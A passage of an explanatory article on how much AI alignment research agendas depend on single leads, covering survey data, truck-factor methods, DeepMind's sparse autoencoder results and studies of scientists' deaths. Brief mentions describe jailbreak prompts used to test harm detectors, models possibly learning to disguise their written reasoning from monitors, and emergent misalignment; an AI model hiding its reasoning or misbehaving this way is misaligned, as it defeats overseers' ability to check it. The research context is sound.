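# Key-Person Dependence in AI Alignment Research

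## What it means for an alignment agenda to depend on one person

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what their developers and users intend, including in untested situations and on tasks that people cannot easily check. Researchers organize much of this work into research agendas, which are lines of work that share a problem, a method and a reason for expecting the method to help. An agenda often spans several papers and teams. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, covers about 70 agendas and describes their boundaries as messy. It says that what makes something an agenda may be similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators."

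Alignment agendas differ greatly in how much they depend on a research lead, the person who chooses an agenda's questions, judges its results and directs others' work on it. A project has key-person dependence if losing one or two people would stop or greatly weaken it. Software engineers measure this with the truck factor, the smallest number of people whose loss would leave a project unable to continue. More than 500 people work on what Arb calls iterative alignment, the routine work of adjusting a model's behavior through its training. It has no leader, so no single resignation could end it. Other agendas have one researcher who invented them, explains them and does most of the work.

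### What a lead supplies

A lead may perform five functions. A team can lose one without losing the others, and each loss harms a different part of the work.

An agenda most obviously depends on one person when that person chooses its problems. Managers at AI companies have less say in this choice than an outsider might expect. Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that he very rarely gets to have anybody work on anything, because researchers work on what they are going to work on. When the person who picks the questions leaves, projects already under way mostly continue, but new ones don't start. The team can keep publishing on its old questions for months before anyone outside notices that it has no new ones.

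Technical judgment, which is harder to pin down, is the ability to tell whether a result means anything and to drop a project that is going nowhere. Much of it is tacit knowledge, skill that people use but have not written down and perhaps cannot. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 statement from Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, shows that this judgment can fail even with the lead in place. The team, which studies what neural networks compute internally, had spent much of 2024 improving one tool's scores on standard measures without knowing what score would be good enough. If a team loses its best judge, the first thing it stops doing is dropping weak projects. The DeepMind team responded to its own failure with a rule that researchers explore for a fixed period (it aims for two weeks), then find an objective test or move on. A team can keep using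 such a rule after whoever wrote it leaves, though somebody still has to pick a good test.

Leads also recruit and train researchers. Neel Nanda, who runs that DeepMind team, has about 50 former trainees from MATS, a program that places newcomers with experienced mentors, according to his MATS profile, *Neel Nanda*. When someone who trains this many people leaves, the current staff remain, but fewer newcomers are trained. The resulting shortage of capable researchers appears later, perhaps too late for anyone to connect it with the departure.

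An agenda can also depend on one person for access to money and computing power. A 2023 index of alignment agendas, whose lead compiler was Gavin, included an interpretability project with one staff member, Victor Levoso, and $86,000 in funding. In a case like that, one person holds both the agenda and the grant. If access is lost, experiments on large models halt almost at once because they need computing time every week, while a theorist can continue until the salary runs out.

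The remaining function is maintaining the group's standing with its host institution, the company, university, charity or agency that employs the group and controls its money and hiring. Safety staff are a small minority at the big AI companies, under 5% of the total at each of the five for which Arb gives a figure, so someone senior has to argue for their hiring slots and computing time. This may be the lead or an internal sponsor, a senior person who protects the team but may do no research. When a sponsor leaves, work may not stop immediately, but the team starts losing arguments about resources and has to drop its most expensive plans first.

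### Why alignment is exposed

Every research field has people like this, but alignment has unusually few other researchers to back them up. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts technical AI safety, a somewhat wider category than alignment, at about 600 full-time equivalents, with another 500 people in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. These are rough counts, based on team pages, LinkedIn, published output and what the author called an intuitive guess. Readers objected that the numbers for Google DeepMind and Anthropic looked too low, and the author conceded that they might be.

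The typical group is tiny, and an undercount at the big companies would hardly change that. Of the 66 active organizations in the table, 38 have five or fewer full-time staff, and the median is five. Five organizations have exactly one full-time staff member, and fifteen are listed under a single researcher's name.

A large company can have only a few people working on a given agenda. Arb's compilers estimated staff by agenda rather than by organization. They spent only about two hours on each entry and their ranges are wide, but the estimates still differ strikingly between agendas.

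| Agenda | What it studies | Researchers named | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-like AGI safety | The brain circuits behind human social instincts, as a guide to designing AI | Steve Byrnes | 1–5 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | A mathematical theory of agents and of what it means for two to be aligned | Vanessa Kosoy and two others | 3 |
| Heuristic explanations | Formal explanations of a network that predict when it will behave in extreme ways | Jacob Hilton and four others | 1–10 |
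| Natural abstractions | How concepts form, and whether one system's concepts translate into another's | John Wentworth and four others | 1–10 |
| Sparse coding | Splitting a network's internal activity into readable features | Leo Gao and eight others | 50–100 |

Eighteen of the sixty-odd agendas with a staff estimate have an upper figure of ten people or fewer, and the theoretical agendas cluster in that group. Arb describes the 2025 agendas as "less charisma-based" than before, but in a list of changes to how it sorted the field. The remark is therefore weak evidence that the field itself has become less dependent on individuals.

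Experienced replacements are scarce too, because the field has grown so quickly that few people in it have already led an agenda through a difficult period. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* follows an earlier estimate by the same author of about 300 technical staff in 2022. On those figures, roughly half of the 2025 workforce had been in the field for three years or less. Interpretability grew even faster. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, said it had expanded from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

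Those few also have other offers. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer (the design behind today's language models), left Google DeepMind for OpenAI. Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to bring in Shazeer and part of his startup's team, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). A day later John Jumper, who won a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, announced that he was leaving DeepMind for Anthropic after nearly nine years, according to The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*. Neither led alignment research, but these three companies also employ many of the field's leads. If $2 billion did not keep Shazeer at Google, a safety team's budget is unlikely to determine where its lead works.

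### Why agendas end

When an agenda stops soon after its lead leaves, the departure may not be the cause. The agenda may have ended because its backers stopped believing in it, its host withdrew support, or its results were poor. Any of these can also drive the lead out, so the resignation and the end of the agenda may have the same cause.

A team that closes after its leader leaves did not necessarily depend on that leader. Suppose a lead's experiments fail for a year. The company halves the team's computing budget, the lead takes another job in the spring, and the company closes the team in the summer. A better retention offer would not have saved the work. The same problem makes it hard to judge the best-known case, OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company dissolved in 2024 after both its leaders left.

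Two questions help to separate the causes: what changed first, and would the work have continued had the person stayed?

Answering the first question requires dating the results, the budget decisions, the expressions of doubt and the resignation. These dates can be misleading, because people usually decide things well before they announce them, and a lead who has privately lost faith in the agenda may keep defending it in public for some time. Still, if the funding was lost before the lead left, the departure cannot explain the loss unless the host already knew the lead was leaving.

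The second question is counterfactual, so the evidence is always indirect. Similar teams that kept their leads are the nearest thing to a control group. It also helps to know whether the remaining staff continued the work when they had the same funding, and whether anyone elsewhere took it up. An agenda probably had a problem with its results if it faded everywhere, including where the leads stayed, but more likely lost its support if it ended at one host and did well at another.

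An agenda can stall because a key person leaves or because its central idea fails, and the two causes need different remedies. A succession plan, which sets out in advance who will take over a role and with what authority, protects against a departure. It does nothing for a failed idea, and it might keep a bad agenda going longer than it should.

The public record is often too thin to show whether an agenda depended on one person. Gavin complained in 2023 that the field had no common knowledge of what researchers had abandoned or why, although its active agendas had changed completely in five years. Arb's 2025 review has a "graveyard" for inactive work, but it lists two entries and gives no cause for either.

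### A decline with the lead still in place

Google DeepMind's interpretability team is a useful comparison because it cut back a major line of work in March 2025 while Nanda continued to lead the team.

The work concerned sparse autoencoders. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, and a single number rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognize. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to rebuild each list from a few items in a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each item, or latent, will match a concept such as "legal language" or "deception." Nobody knows the true concepts inside a model, so researchers had been scoring these tools on how accurately they rebuilt the activations and how few items they needed, but neither score shows whether a tool is useful.

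Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, including Nanda, therefore tested it on a practical task, detecting users' requests for harmful help. They compared it with a linear probe, a basic classifier that learns from labeled examples which weighted sum of the activations indicates harm. They trained both kinds of detector on about 4,000 prompts to one of Google's Gemma models and tested them on 3,850 prompts from different datasets. Some of the test prompts were disguised with jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's refusals) that were not in the training set. The team expected a detector built from a few readable concepts to work better on unfamiliar prompts because it would be less able to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

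Detectors built from autoencoder latents did worse than the ordinary probe, which was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector using one latent could not fit even the training data. One using about 20 latents fitted the training data and handled similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe was also less accurate on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations than on the originals, which suggests that the autoencoder was discarding relevant information.

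The team called these results disheartening but not enough on their own to justify a change of direction. They also weighed parallel negative findings on other uses of the tool, such as steering a model's behavior or making it forget things. One of the parallel projects, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), was not fully independent, because Nanda and Rajamanoharan both co-wrote the paper. It weakened the autoencoders' one clear success in the DeepMind project, the discovery of misleading patterns in the training data, by getting similar results with simpler methods. The team decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority "for the moment," but kept them as a tool for exploration and left open the possibility of resuming that research if someone made real progress on their flaws.

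The order of events complicates the case a little, because the MATS profile dates Nanda's growing pessimism about ambitious interpretability to the middle of 2024, well before the team published these results. A lead who doubts a method may test it more harshly. But the team had expected autoencoders to have an advantage on this task and reported being surprised when they lost. Poor results remain the best explanation, though Nanda's falling confidence also contributed.

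Nanda stayed, so this case shows unusually directly whether the work would have continued if its leader had not left. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) presented the team's wider turn away from complete reverse-engineering in December 2025, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) still placed him at Google DeepMind in October 2026. Had he resigned in April 2025, people might well have attributed the decision to his departure.

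The agenda also continued after one team stepped back. Arb's review, which covers work up to the end of November 2025, lists 44 papers and posts on sparse coding and estimates that 50 to 100 people still work on it. Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in a similar direction to DeepMind's, away from the long-term aim of decomposing networks completely and toward safety work that could be useful within 18 months. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) attributes that shift largely to new demands, such as investigating real misbehavior and monitoring models that do more of their reasoning without writing it down. DeepMind's reason was disappointing experiments, so each team's decision only weakly supports the other's.

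## Measuring how much a project depends on a few people

Key-person dependence is easiest to measure in software, because programmers' tools record who changed which file and when. The concern dates back to at least 1994, when an employee of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology returned from a meeting where the main objection to the programming language Python was its dependence on its creator, Guido van Rossum. People there wanted to know whether Python would survive without him. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino, Passos and colleagues, 2016) retells that episode and offers a way to estimate such dependence for any project with a recorded history.

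### The truck factor algorithm

The method starts from a project's current source files, leaving out documentation, images and code copied from elsewhere. It merges accounts that seem to belong to the same person. Then, for each file and each developer who has worked on it, it calculates a degree of authorship (DOA):

DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise. DL is the number of changes the developer has made to the file, and AC is the number everyone else has made. The formula takes the logarithm of AC, so each further change by other people lowers the score by less than the one before. The weights come from earlier experiments on other software.

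A developer counts as an author of the file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score for that file. "Author" here means someone who could maintain the file, and a file can have several. Suppose one developer creates a file and changes it ten times, while a colleague changes it five times. The creator scores about 5.46 and the colleague about 3.34. The colleague meets the minimum but has only 61% of the creator's score, so the creator is the sole author. If the colleague had made nine changes, both would be authors.

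The algorithm then repeatedly removes the developer who is an author of the most files, until fewer than half of the files still have an author. The truck factor is the number of people removed. The 50% threshold is an assumption about when a project gets into serious trouble. Removing the developer with the most files each time is a shortcut, and it can overstate the truck factor when losing a different, smaller group would also take the project below the threshold.

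Avelino and colleagues used this method to estimate the truck factors of 133 popular projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Forty-five projects (34%) had a truck factor of one, and 42 (31%) had a truck factor of two. The Linux kernel had the highest, at 57.

A project's truck factor can depend heavily on which files are included. Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs, has thousands of short installation recipes written by outside contributors. Its truck factor is 250 with the recipes and 2 without them.

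The researchers also asked developers whether the results were right and got usable answers about 62 projects. For 49 of them, developers agreed at least partly that the algorithm had found the main authors. Developers of only 30 projects agreed at least partly that losing those people would cause trouble, while developers of 27 disagreed, mostly because they thought others could take over. The algorithm is therefore better at finding the main authors than at predicting whether a project would struggle without them.

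### What happened when the main developers left

Real departures show whether others take over. Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, looked for such departures in 1,932 popular GitHub projects. They recalculated each project's truck factor every year and counted a developer as gone if their last change came at least a year before the project's most recent one. Of these projects, 57% had a truck factor of one and 25% had a truck factor of two.

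At some point 315 projects (16%) lost all their main developers. Of these losses, 59% came in the first two years of development. Of the 315 projects, 128 (41%) survived, meaning that they gained at least one new main developer. Usually they gained exactly one, and in 64% of the surviving projects that person took on the role within a year. In about half of the surviving projects, all the new main developers had contributed before the loss. Surviving projects were no larger than the others at the time of the loss, but they were younger, with a median age of three years rather than four.

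The researchers then wrote to the rescuers, and 33 replied. Just over half of those who gave a motive said they took over because they were using the software. Twelve said that friendly, active owners or members had helped them, which was the most common answer about what helped. The most common obstacle was lack of time, followed by difficulty getting permission to change the main copy of the code, often because the only people who could grant it had left.

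Some of these departures were temporary. When the researchers tested their one-year rule, they found that 18% of main developers had at some point returned after more than a year away. *Myth* (2024), which disputes that losing core developers is a critical problem for open-source communities, cites a study of 18 projects in which every core developer took at least one break. Those who abandoned a project had a 35% to 55% chance of returning.

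The 41% survival rate probably doesn't apply to alignment research. An abandoned program has users who need it fixed, and anyone can copy the code and continue the work. Few people outside an alignment team need its next result as much, and they may not have the team's unpublished results or computing budget. But several developers of company-backed projects told the researchers that the truck factor hardly mattered to them, because the company would keep the project going. Some alignment teams also belong to an organization that would continue their work, as long as it still wanted the research.

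Later researchers have counted differently. *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026) covers 189.9 million projects and counts the smallest number of developers who together made half of a project's changes. By that measure, about 84% of projects depend on one person, although the collection includes far more than the popular projects in the earlier samples. The study also notes that a developer with several identities looks like several people, which makes a project seem safer than it is. *Tracking Down Software Cluster Bombs* (2025) counts a project as depending on one person only if that person made 80% of the changes. A project where one developer made 60% of the changes would have a factor of one under the 2026 definition and a higher factor under the 2025 definition.

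All these measures treat writing code as a sign of understanding it. *The Substrate Collapse* (2026) argues that AI code generation has made this inference invalid. If so, a project could have three recorded authors even though nobody knows how it works. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) began to examine how AI-written code affects truck factor estimates.

### Counting tasks in a research agenda

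Research has no good equivalent of a source file. A paper's author list shows who contributed to the last piece of work, but it doesn't show who could do the next one alone. A team can measure its dependence on particular people better by listing the tasks its agenda needs and marking who could do each one unaided. The table does this for an invented agenda in which four people train small models to conceal information and then look for ways to extract it.

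| Task | Ada | Bram | Chen | Dina | People able to do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the next question | Yes | | | | 1 |
| Judge whether a result is sound | Yes | Yes | | | 2 |
| Develop the theory | Yes | Yes | | | 2 |
| Train the test models | | | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Maintain the evaluation code | | | Yes | | 1 |
| Write up results | Yes | Yes | | Yes | 3 |
| Train newcomers | Yes | Yes | | | 2 |
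| Secure grants and computing time | Yes | | | | 1 |
| **Tasks each person can do** | **6** | **4** | **2** | **2** | |

Ada is removed first because she can do the most tasks. Without her, nobody can choose questions or secure money, but the team can still do six of the eight tasks. Removing Bram next leaves nobody who can judge results, develop the theory or train newcomers. The team can then do only three tasks, fewer than half, so the truck factor is two.

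That figure understates the risk. A program can keep running after it loses the maintainers of a few files, but a research agenda will run out of work if nobody can choose its questions, even if the team can do everything else. If we assume instead that the agenda stops as soon as any task has nobody to do it, the truck factor is one, because the work would stop without either Ada or Chen, who alone maintains the evaluation code. Another engineer could probably learn the code in a few months, whereas the team might never find someone who chooses questions as well as Ada. The table would therefore be more useful if it included a rough guess at how long each skill would take to replace.

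The Homebrew problem also arises here. Suppose someone splits "maintain the evaluation code" into preparing data, scoring answers and reporting results, all of which only Chen can do. The table now has ten tasks, and exactly half can still be done without Ada and Bram, so the original rule requires removing a third person. The truck factor rises from two to three even though nobody has learned to do a new task.

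The entries can also be out of date. A developer of one project in the 2016 study complained that the algorithm measured "capital (existing files) rather than activity (current commits)." Ada's team could make the same mistake by marking people as able to do work they last did three years ago. Asking who did each task during the past year, especially while Ada was away, would give a more accurate table.

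Even an accurate table leaves out some of what a lead contributes. Judgment is the hardest part to record, because a "yes" for Bram means that Bram can assess a result, not that the assessment is usually right. If Bram misses half of the errors that Ada would catch, the team may keep publishing at its old rate after Ada leaves, and the count won't reflect the decline in quality.

An internal sponsor has no column, because the sponsor does none of the research. Yet Ada may get computing time only because one executive trusts the team, and that executive's resignation could do more damage than Chen's. Reputation has no column for a similar reason. Bram might write as good a grant application as Ada and still be turned down, because the funder was backing Ada. In 2015, a developer of the game library libGDX raised a related objection, telling the researchers that the truck factor is mostly about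 lost institutional memory, which no automatic system can measure unless all of a project's communication is public.

The truck factor also does not account for common-cause departures, in which several people leave for the same reason at about the same time and so cannot stand in for one another. If Ada leaves because the central idea has failed, Bram, who understands the theory best of those remaining, will probably be the next to realize it. A truck factor of two then gives the agenda little more protection than a truck factor of one.

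### Small agendas in the annual surveys

Outsiders can't fill in such a table for a real alignment team, but they can see whose names appear beside an agenda and whether the agenda is still listed a year later. The annual "Shallow review" surveys, which began with Gavin's 2023 index, allow a rough check. In 2023, nine agendas had one name beside them and twelve had two. The survey listed only "some names" for each agenda, so the number of names can be smaller than the staff. The entry for the interpretability startup Leap, for example, named one person and estimated a staff of five.

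Six of the nine one-name agendas still had an active entry in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024). The three without one were Victor Levoso's interpretability project, Rubi Hudson's work on predictions that influence the outcomes they predict, and Stuart Armstrong's concept extrapolation, which aimed to extend the concepts an AI system learns in training to new situations.

An agenda's absence from a survey is weak evidence that work on it has stopped. The 2024 survey first appeared without Steve Byrnes's agenda on human social instincts, so anyone comparing the two lists that week would have counted it as lost, although Byrnes had been working on it all year. He pointed out the omission in a comment, with a link to a review of his year's work, and one of the compilers added it.

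Several of the one-name and two-name agendas left a trail that continues into 2025:

| Agenda in 2023 | People named in 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social-instinct AGI | Steve Byrnes | Active, after an initial omission | Active as brain-like AGI safety |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Vanessa Kosoy | Active, two people named | Active, three people named |
| Natural abstractions | John Wentworth | Active, four people named | Active, five people named |
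| Concept extrapolation | Stuart Armstrong | No active entry | Armstrong named under other agendas |
| Hierarchical agency | Jan Kulveit, Tomáš Gavenčiak | Active, six people named | Kulveit's work listed under a broader heading |
| Cognitive emulation | Connor Leahy, Gabriel Alfour | Active as cognitive software | No public output |
| Externalized reasoning oversight | Tamera Lanham, Ansh Radhakrishnan | No public output | Similar work active as chain-of-thought monitoring |

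A list of agendas with paper trails over-represents those that survived. The first three rows are agendas that Byrnes, Kosoy and Wentworth are still working on, so their survival doesn't show what would happen if these researchers left. The 2019 software study avoided this problem by measuring survival only in projects whose main developers had left.

The last row, externalized reasoning oversight, is more informative. This was a plan at Anthropic to make models reason in readable English so that people could check the reasoning and penalize anything dangerous. It had no public output in 2024. By late 2025, Arb Research estimated that 10 to 100 people were working on chain-of-thought monitoring, which also checks a model's written reasoning, with funding from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Neither of the people listed for the original plan in 2023 is listed for chain-of-thought monitoring.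 The later researchers had a new concern, that training against bad reasoning might teach models to disguise it, and the lists don't show how much they took from the earlier plan. Still, the general idea gained staff after public output under the original name had stopped.

In 2025, Arb listed three organizations, including Conjecture, the company behind cognitive emulation, as having no public output but being otherwise active. A company can do extensive research without publishing it, so this category doesn't show whether an agenda has stalled or is continuing privately.

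The surveys' "Graveyard" lists mix several kinds of ending, so they are less definite than they sound. *Appendices to the live agendas*, a companion to the 2023 survey, listed debate in its graveyard, noting that it had been renamed. In debate, AI systems argue with each other so that a less capable judge can find the truth. By 2025 researchers were again publishing new debate methods under the old name.

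The 2024 graveyard included David Krueger's lab at Cambridge, although the same survey listed Krueger's lab as active at Mila, a research institute in Montreal. It also included MIRI's agent foundations work, with a note that some researchers continued elsewhere, and "the name" of OpenAI's Superalignment team. A reader objected that OpenAI had dissolved the team, not just its name. One of the compilers answered that the agenda was still alive in another OpenAI group and elsewhere in the field. They were partly arguing about different things, since a team can close while its agenda continues. The two entries in the 2025 graveyard were half of FAIR, Meta's AI research lab, and "science of evals," which included a pointer to related work.

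All the surveys rely on public information, and the compilers spent only about an hour on each entry in 2024 and two hours in 2025. The 2025 team also split and merged many agendas and searched more thoroughly, collecting about 800 links, up from 300 the year before. Extra names beside an agenda may therefore reflect a better search. The consultancy AE Studio found that the titles of all three outputs in its 2025 entry were invented, although the links led to real work. But for most agendas that seemed to have no output, the 2025 team asked the people involved whether it had missed anything.

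The "less charisma-based" remark comes from the same re-sorting, in which Arb grouped agendas more by type of solution. The 2024 survey had headings such as "Anthropic: Bowman/Perez" and "Krueger Lab Mila." If a compiler moves Bowman and Perez's work under the name of a method, their names disappear from the heading, but the work depends on them as much as before. Staff estimates reflect the field itself slightly better than headings do, and they have changed little for the oldest one-person agendas. The estimate for Byrnes's agenda went from one person in 2023 to between one and five in 2025, and the estimate for Kosoy's went from two to three.

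Some newer agendas look less dependent on a few people. Research on emergent misalignment began with the finding that training a model on a narrow form of bad behavior can make it misbehave much more widely. By late 2025 an estimated 10 to 50 researchers were working on it, including people at OpenAI and the research group Truthful AI. An agenda that several groups can pursue from a published result should be less exposed to one departure than an agenda its founder has mostly not written down. If the field has become less dependent on individuals, the growth of agendas like this one is a more likely reason than any change in the older ones.

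## What happens when a leading scientist, inventor or founder is lost

To estimate what a person contributed, economists study unexpected deaths and forced dismissals rather than resignations, because a resignation and a group's decline can have the same cause. A scientist might resign because the research is failing, but a fatal accident has no such connection to the work. If the scientist's collaborators publish less after the accident, the loss itself is the most likely cause.

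The researchers also have to estimate what would have happened without the loss, since scientists' output rises and falls over a career. They usually pair each person who lost a collaborator with a similar person who didn't, and compare how the two groups' output changed. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Suppose the people who lost a collaborator go from ten papers a year to eight, while the comparison group goes from ten to nine. The estimated effect of the loss is the difference between the two declines, or one paper a year. The estimate is credible only if the two groups' output was following similar trends before the loss, which researchers can check.

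### Close collaborators

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied the coauthors of eminent American life scientists. They selected 10,349 scientists, about 5% of the profession, for their citations, funding, patents or honors. Of these, 112 died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. Those 112 had 5,267 coauthors on medical school faculties. The researchers matched 96% of these coauthors with coauthors of eminent scientists who hadn't died, then counted both groups' papers, giving more weight to papers in frequently cited journals.

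The coauthors' weighted output fell by about 8%, or about 5% excluding papers written with the star. The drop became statistically clear only after three or four years, and the researchers found no sign of recovery. They suggest that coauthors take time to use up the star's last ideas, and may not feel the full effect until they have to apply for a new grant.

The researchers concluded that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas. The quarter of coauthors whose topics overlapped most with the star's suffered an additional loss of about 12%. Interrupted projects can't explain most of the loss, because more than nine years had passed, on average, since a coauthor's last joint paper with the star. Lost patronage isn't a convincing explanation either, because coauthors did no worse if the star had sat on a government grant panel. The researchers couldn't rule out every kind of patronage, though,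 such as influence over journal editors.

In *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, Si and Wang (2026) separated the quality of the surviving coauthors' work from its quantity. They studied 63 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly between 1995 and 2008, pairing each with their coauthors to make 9,263 pairs. For each pair, they calculated a "cognitive distance" from the journals in which the two had published. Two journals are close if they cite other journals in similar proportions, and the distance between two researchers is the average journal distance over all pairings of one's papers with the other's.

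Quality fell significantly only for coauthors who were cognitively close to the dead scientist, and the fall lasted. The number of papers fell for both the closest and the most distant coauthors, and those in between lost least. Si and Wang explain the difference with a simple model in which the loss at distance d, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

L(d) = S × (1 − d)^α + C × d^β

The first term is the loss of shared expertise, which is greatest for close partners. The second is the loss of skills that the survivor lacks, which is greatest for distant ones. S and C set how much each term matters for a given outcome, and α and β are both above 1. If high-quality work depends almost entirely on shared expertise, C is close to zero and the loss shrinks steadily with distance. If the number of papers depends on both, the loss is largest for the closest and most distant partners. The result for distant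 coauthors is less certain, because one statistical model gave a positive estimate when that group was estimated separately. Si and Wang attribute this to the model, and the positive result disappeared when they used a method designed for counts.

These were all stars, but ordinary partners matter too. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) linked American patents to tax records and identified 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. They matched each with a living inventor of the same age who had applied for the same number of patents, then compared 14,150 co-inventors of those who died with 13,350 co-inventors of their living matches. Eight years after the death, the surviving co-inventors earned about 4% less than they otherwise would have, roughly $7,000 a year, and their citation-weighted patents were down 15%. The gap opened gradually, partly because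 a new invention often takes more than a year to become a patent application.

Most of this loss came from joint inventions the pair could no longer make. The survivors' total patents fell by about 9%, but patents they made without the dead partner fell by only about 3%. The effect was larger when the two had worked together for longer, had done so recently and had made a larger share of the survivor's patents together. The researchers argue that partners become more valuable to each other as they learn to collaborate over several projects, so a new partner can't quickly make up the loss. Seniority also mattered, as losing a partner from a lower earnings bracket had no statistically clear effect.

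How often people collaborated made little difference in *Superstar Extinction* but a large one here. Both results can hold if a star supplies ideas even to people who seldom work with the star, while an ordinary partner is valuable mainly because of the shared work. An alignment lead could matter in both ways, since some leads write most of an agenda's theory and also work with the same two or three people for years.

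### Colleagues, students and institutions

People who merely work in the same building seem to lose much less. In April 1933 the new Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish and "politically unreliable" civil servants. Most German professors were civil servants, and within two years the universities had lost about 14% of their physicists, 13% of their chemists and 18% of their mathematicians. In *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger (2009) followed scientists at all 33 German universities from 1925 to 1938 and compared departments that lost people with those that lost nobody.

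The scientists who remained were no less productive after losing local colleagues, even colleagues in their own specialty. In the published version of the study, Waldinger (2012) found no effect from losing even very high-quality colleagues. But losing a coauthor of average quality cut a scientist's productivity by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. Scientists who hadn't written with the dismissed coauthor in the previous four years showed no decline. The data stop in 1938, so they cover at most about five years of losses.

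Jaravel and colleagues found a similar pattern at American firms. Inventors who worked for the same employer as the dead inventor, but had never invented anything with them, did slightly better after the death, perhaps because a promotion or resources became available.

Waldinger (2010) used the dismissal of mathematics professors to study how the quality of a university affects its doctoral students. The quality of local faculty was very important for the students, though it had no effect on professors' productivity. Waldinger's explanation, in an abstract of *Peer Effects in Science*, is that young researchers don't yet belong to a professional network outside their university. *Superstar Extinction* is consistent with this. Former trainees who already had faculty jobs lost no more than other coauthors, and the effect of a star's death was smaller for coauthors with longer careers and undetectable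 after about 25 years.

Departments can decline even if the professors who remain work as well as before. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, Waldinger (2016) later compared the dismissals with wartime bomb damage. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output normally varies), and the reduction persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its physical capital reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. Waldinger told the research-data company Clarivate that the dismissals "effectively killed departments, even in the very long run." Dismissing stars did far more damage than dismissing other scientists because stars attract other successful scientists.

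The department therefore lost both the missing scientists' own work and the people it then failed to recruit. The same could happen to an alignment team. Its remaining members might publish at their usual rate for a year or two while strong applicants follow the lead elsewhere.

Equipment that researchers built for one purpose can be hard to replace. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The returns to physical capital*, studied accidents and other adverse events in laboratories. Scientists who lost only generic equipment recovered, but those who lost specialized equipment and materials they had created over time suffered a persistent drop in output. Scientists in older laboratories were more likely to change direction, and they recovered, presumably because more of what they lost was obsolete. An alignment lead who changes employers may similarly have to leave behind code, test models and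 data, so the lead's productivity can fall as well as the team's.

### Outsiders enter the field

All these results concern people connected to the person who was lost. Researchers who had never worked with a dominant scientist may benefit from the scientist's absence. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested this by following subfields instead of coauthors. The title refers to Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die.

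The researchers studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. They took the papers that each scientist had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life. For each paper, they defined a small subfield of related articles, using a tool that compares subject keywords, titles and abstracts but ignores citations and collaborations. They then compared the resulting 3,076 subfields with 31,142 subfields around similar papers by eminent scientists who were still alive. They excluded the eminent scientists' own papers from the counts.

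After a star scientist's death, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7% and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Both changes grew over time, and because collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, the rise fully offset the fall within five years. Total output rose by about 5%, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change.

The collaborators' fall and the much smaller 5% to 8% fall in *Superstar Extinction* measure different things. The earlier study counted everything a coauthor published, while this one counted only papers in the dead star's subfields, so it leaves out the work of coauthors who moved to other topics. Together, the two figures suggest that many collaborators partly left the star's subject and continued to publish elsewhere.

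Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield while the star was alive. The star's established competitors contributed much less. The newcomers worked on the subfield's mainstream questions, but they drew on more recent ideas from outside it and mostly didn't build on the star's papers. Their work was also disproportionately likely to be highly cited.

The stars had seldom kept outsiders out directly. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on a government grant panel and only three edited a journal. The researchers think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure, since nearly all entry occurred in subfields that had lost an especially accomplished scientist. Entry also appeared weaker where the survivors formed a tight group or where the star's coauthors controlled funding. Those differences were not always statistically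 significant, and they are correlations, because the deaths were not random with respect to how a subfield was organized.

The newcomers' total output didn't increase, so they must have written fewer papers on other subjects, and science as a whole benefited less than their gains suggest. The largest increases came in subfields where the star's work had been losing momentum. Outsiders might not fill the gap as well if the star was still doing excellent work. The researchers declined to draw policy conclusions, noting that a dominant figure may be useful to a young field that needs shared assumptions and methods.

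### Firms that lose their founders

Many alignment groups are small independent organizations, so their dependence on a founder may resemble a startup's more than a university department's. *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (Becker and Hvide, 2022) studied the deaths of nearly 1,500 founders by comparing their firms with similar ones whose founders were alive. According to Monash University's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*, the firms came from Norwegian tax records on 73,000 companies founded between 1999 and 2015, and a founder was anyone who owned at least 10% of the company at the start.

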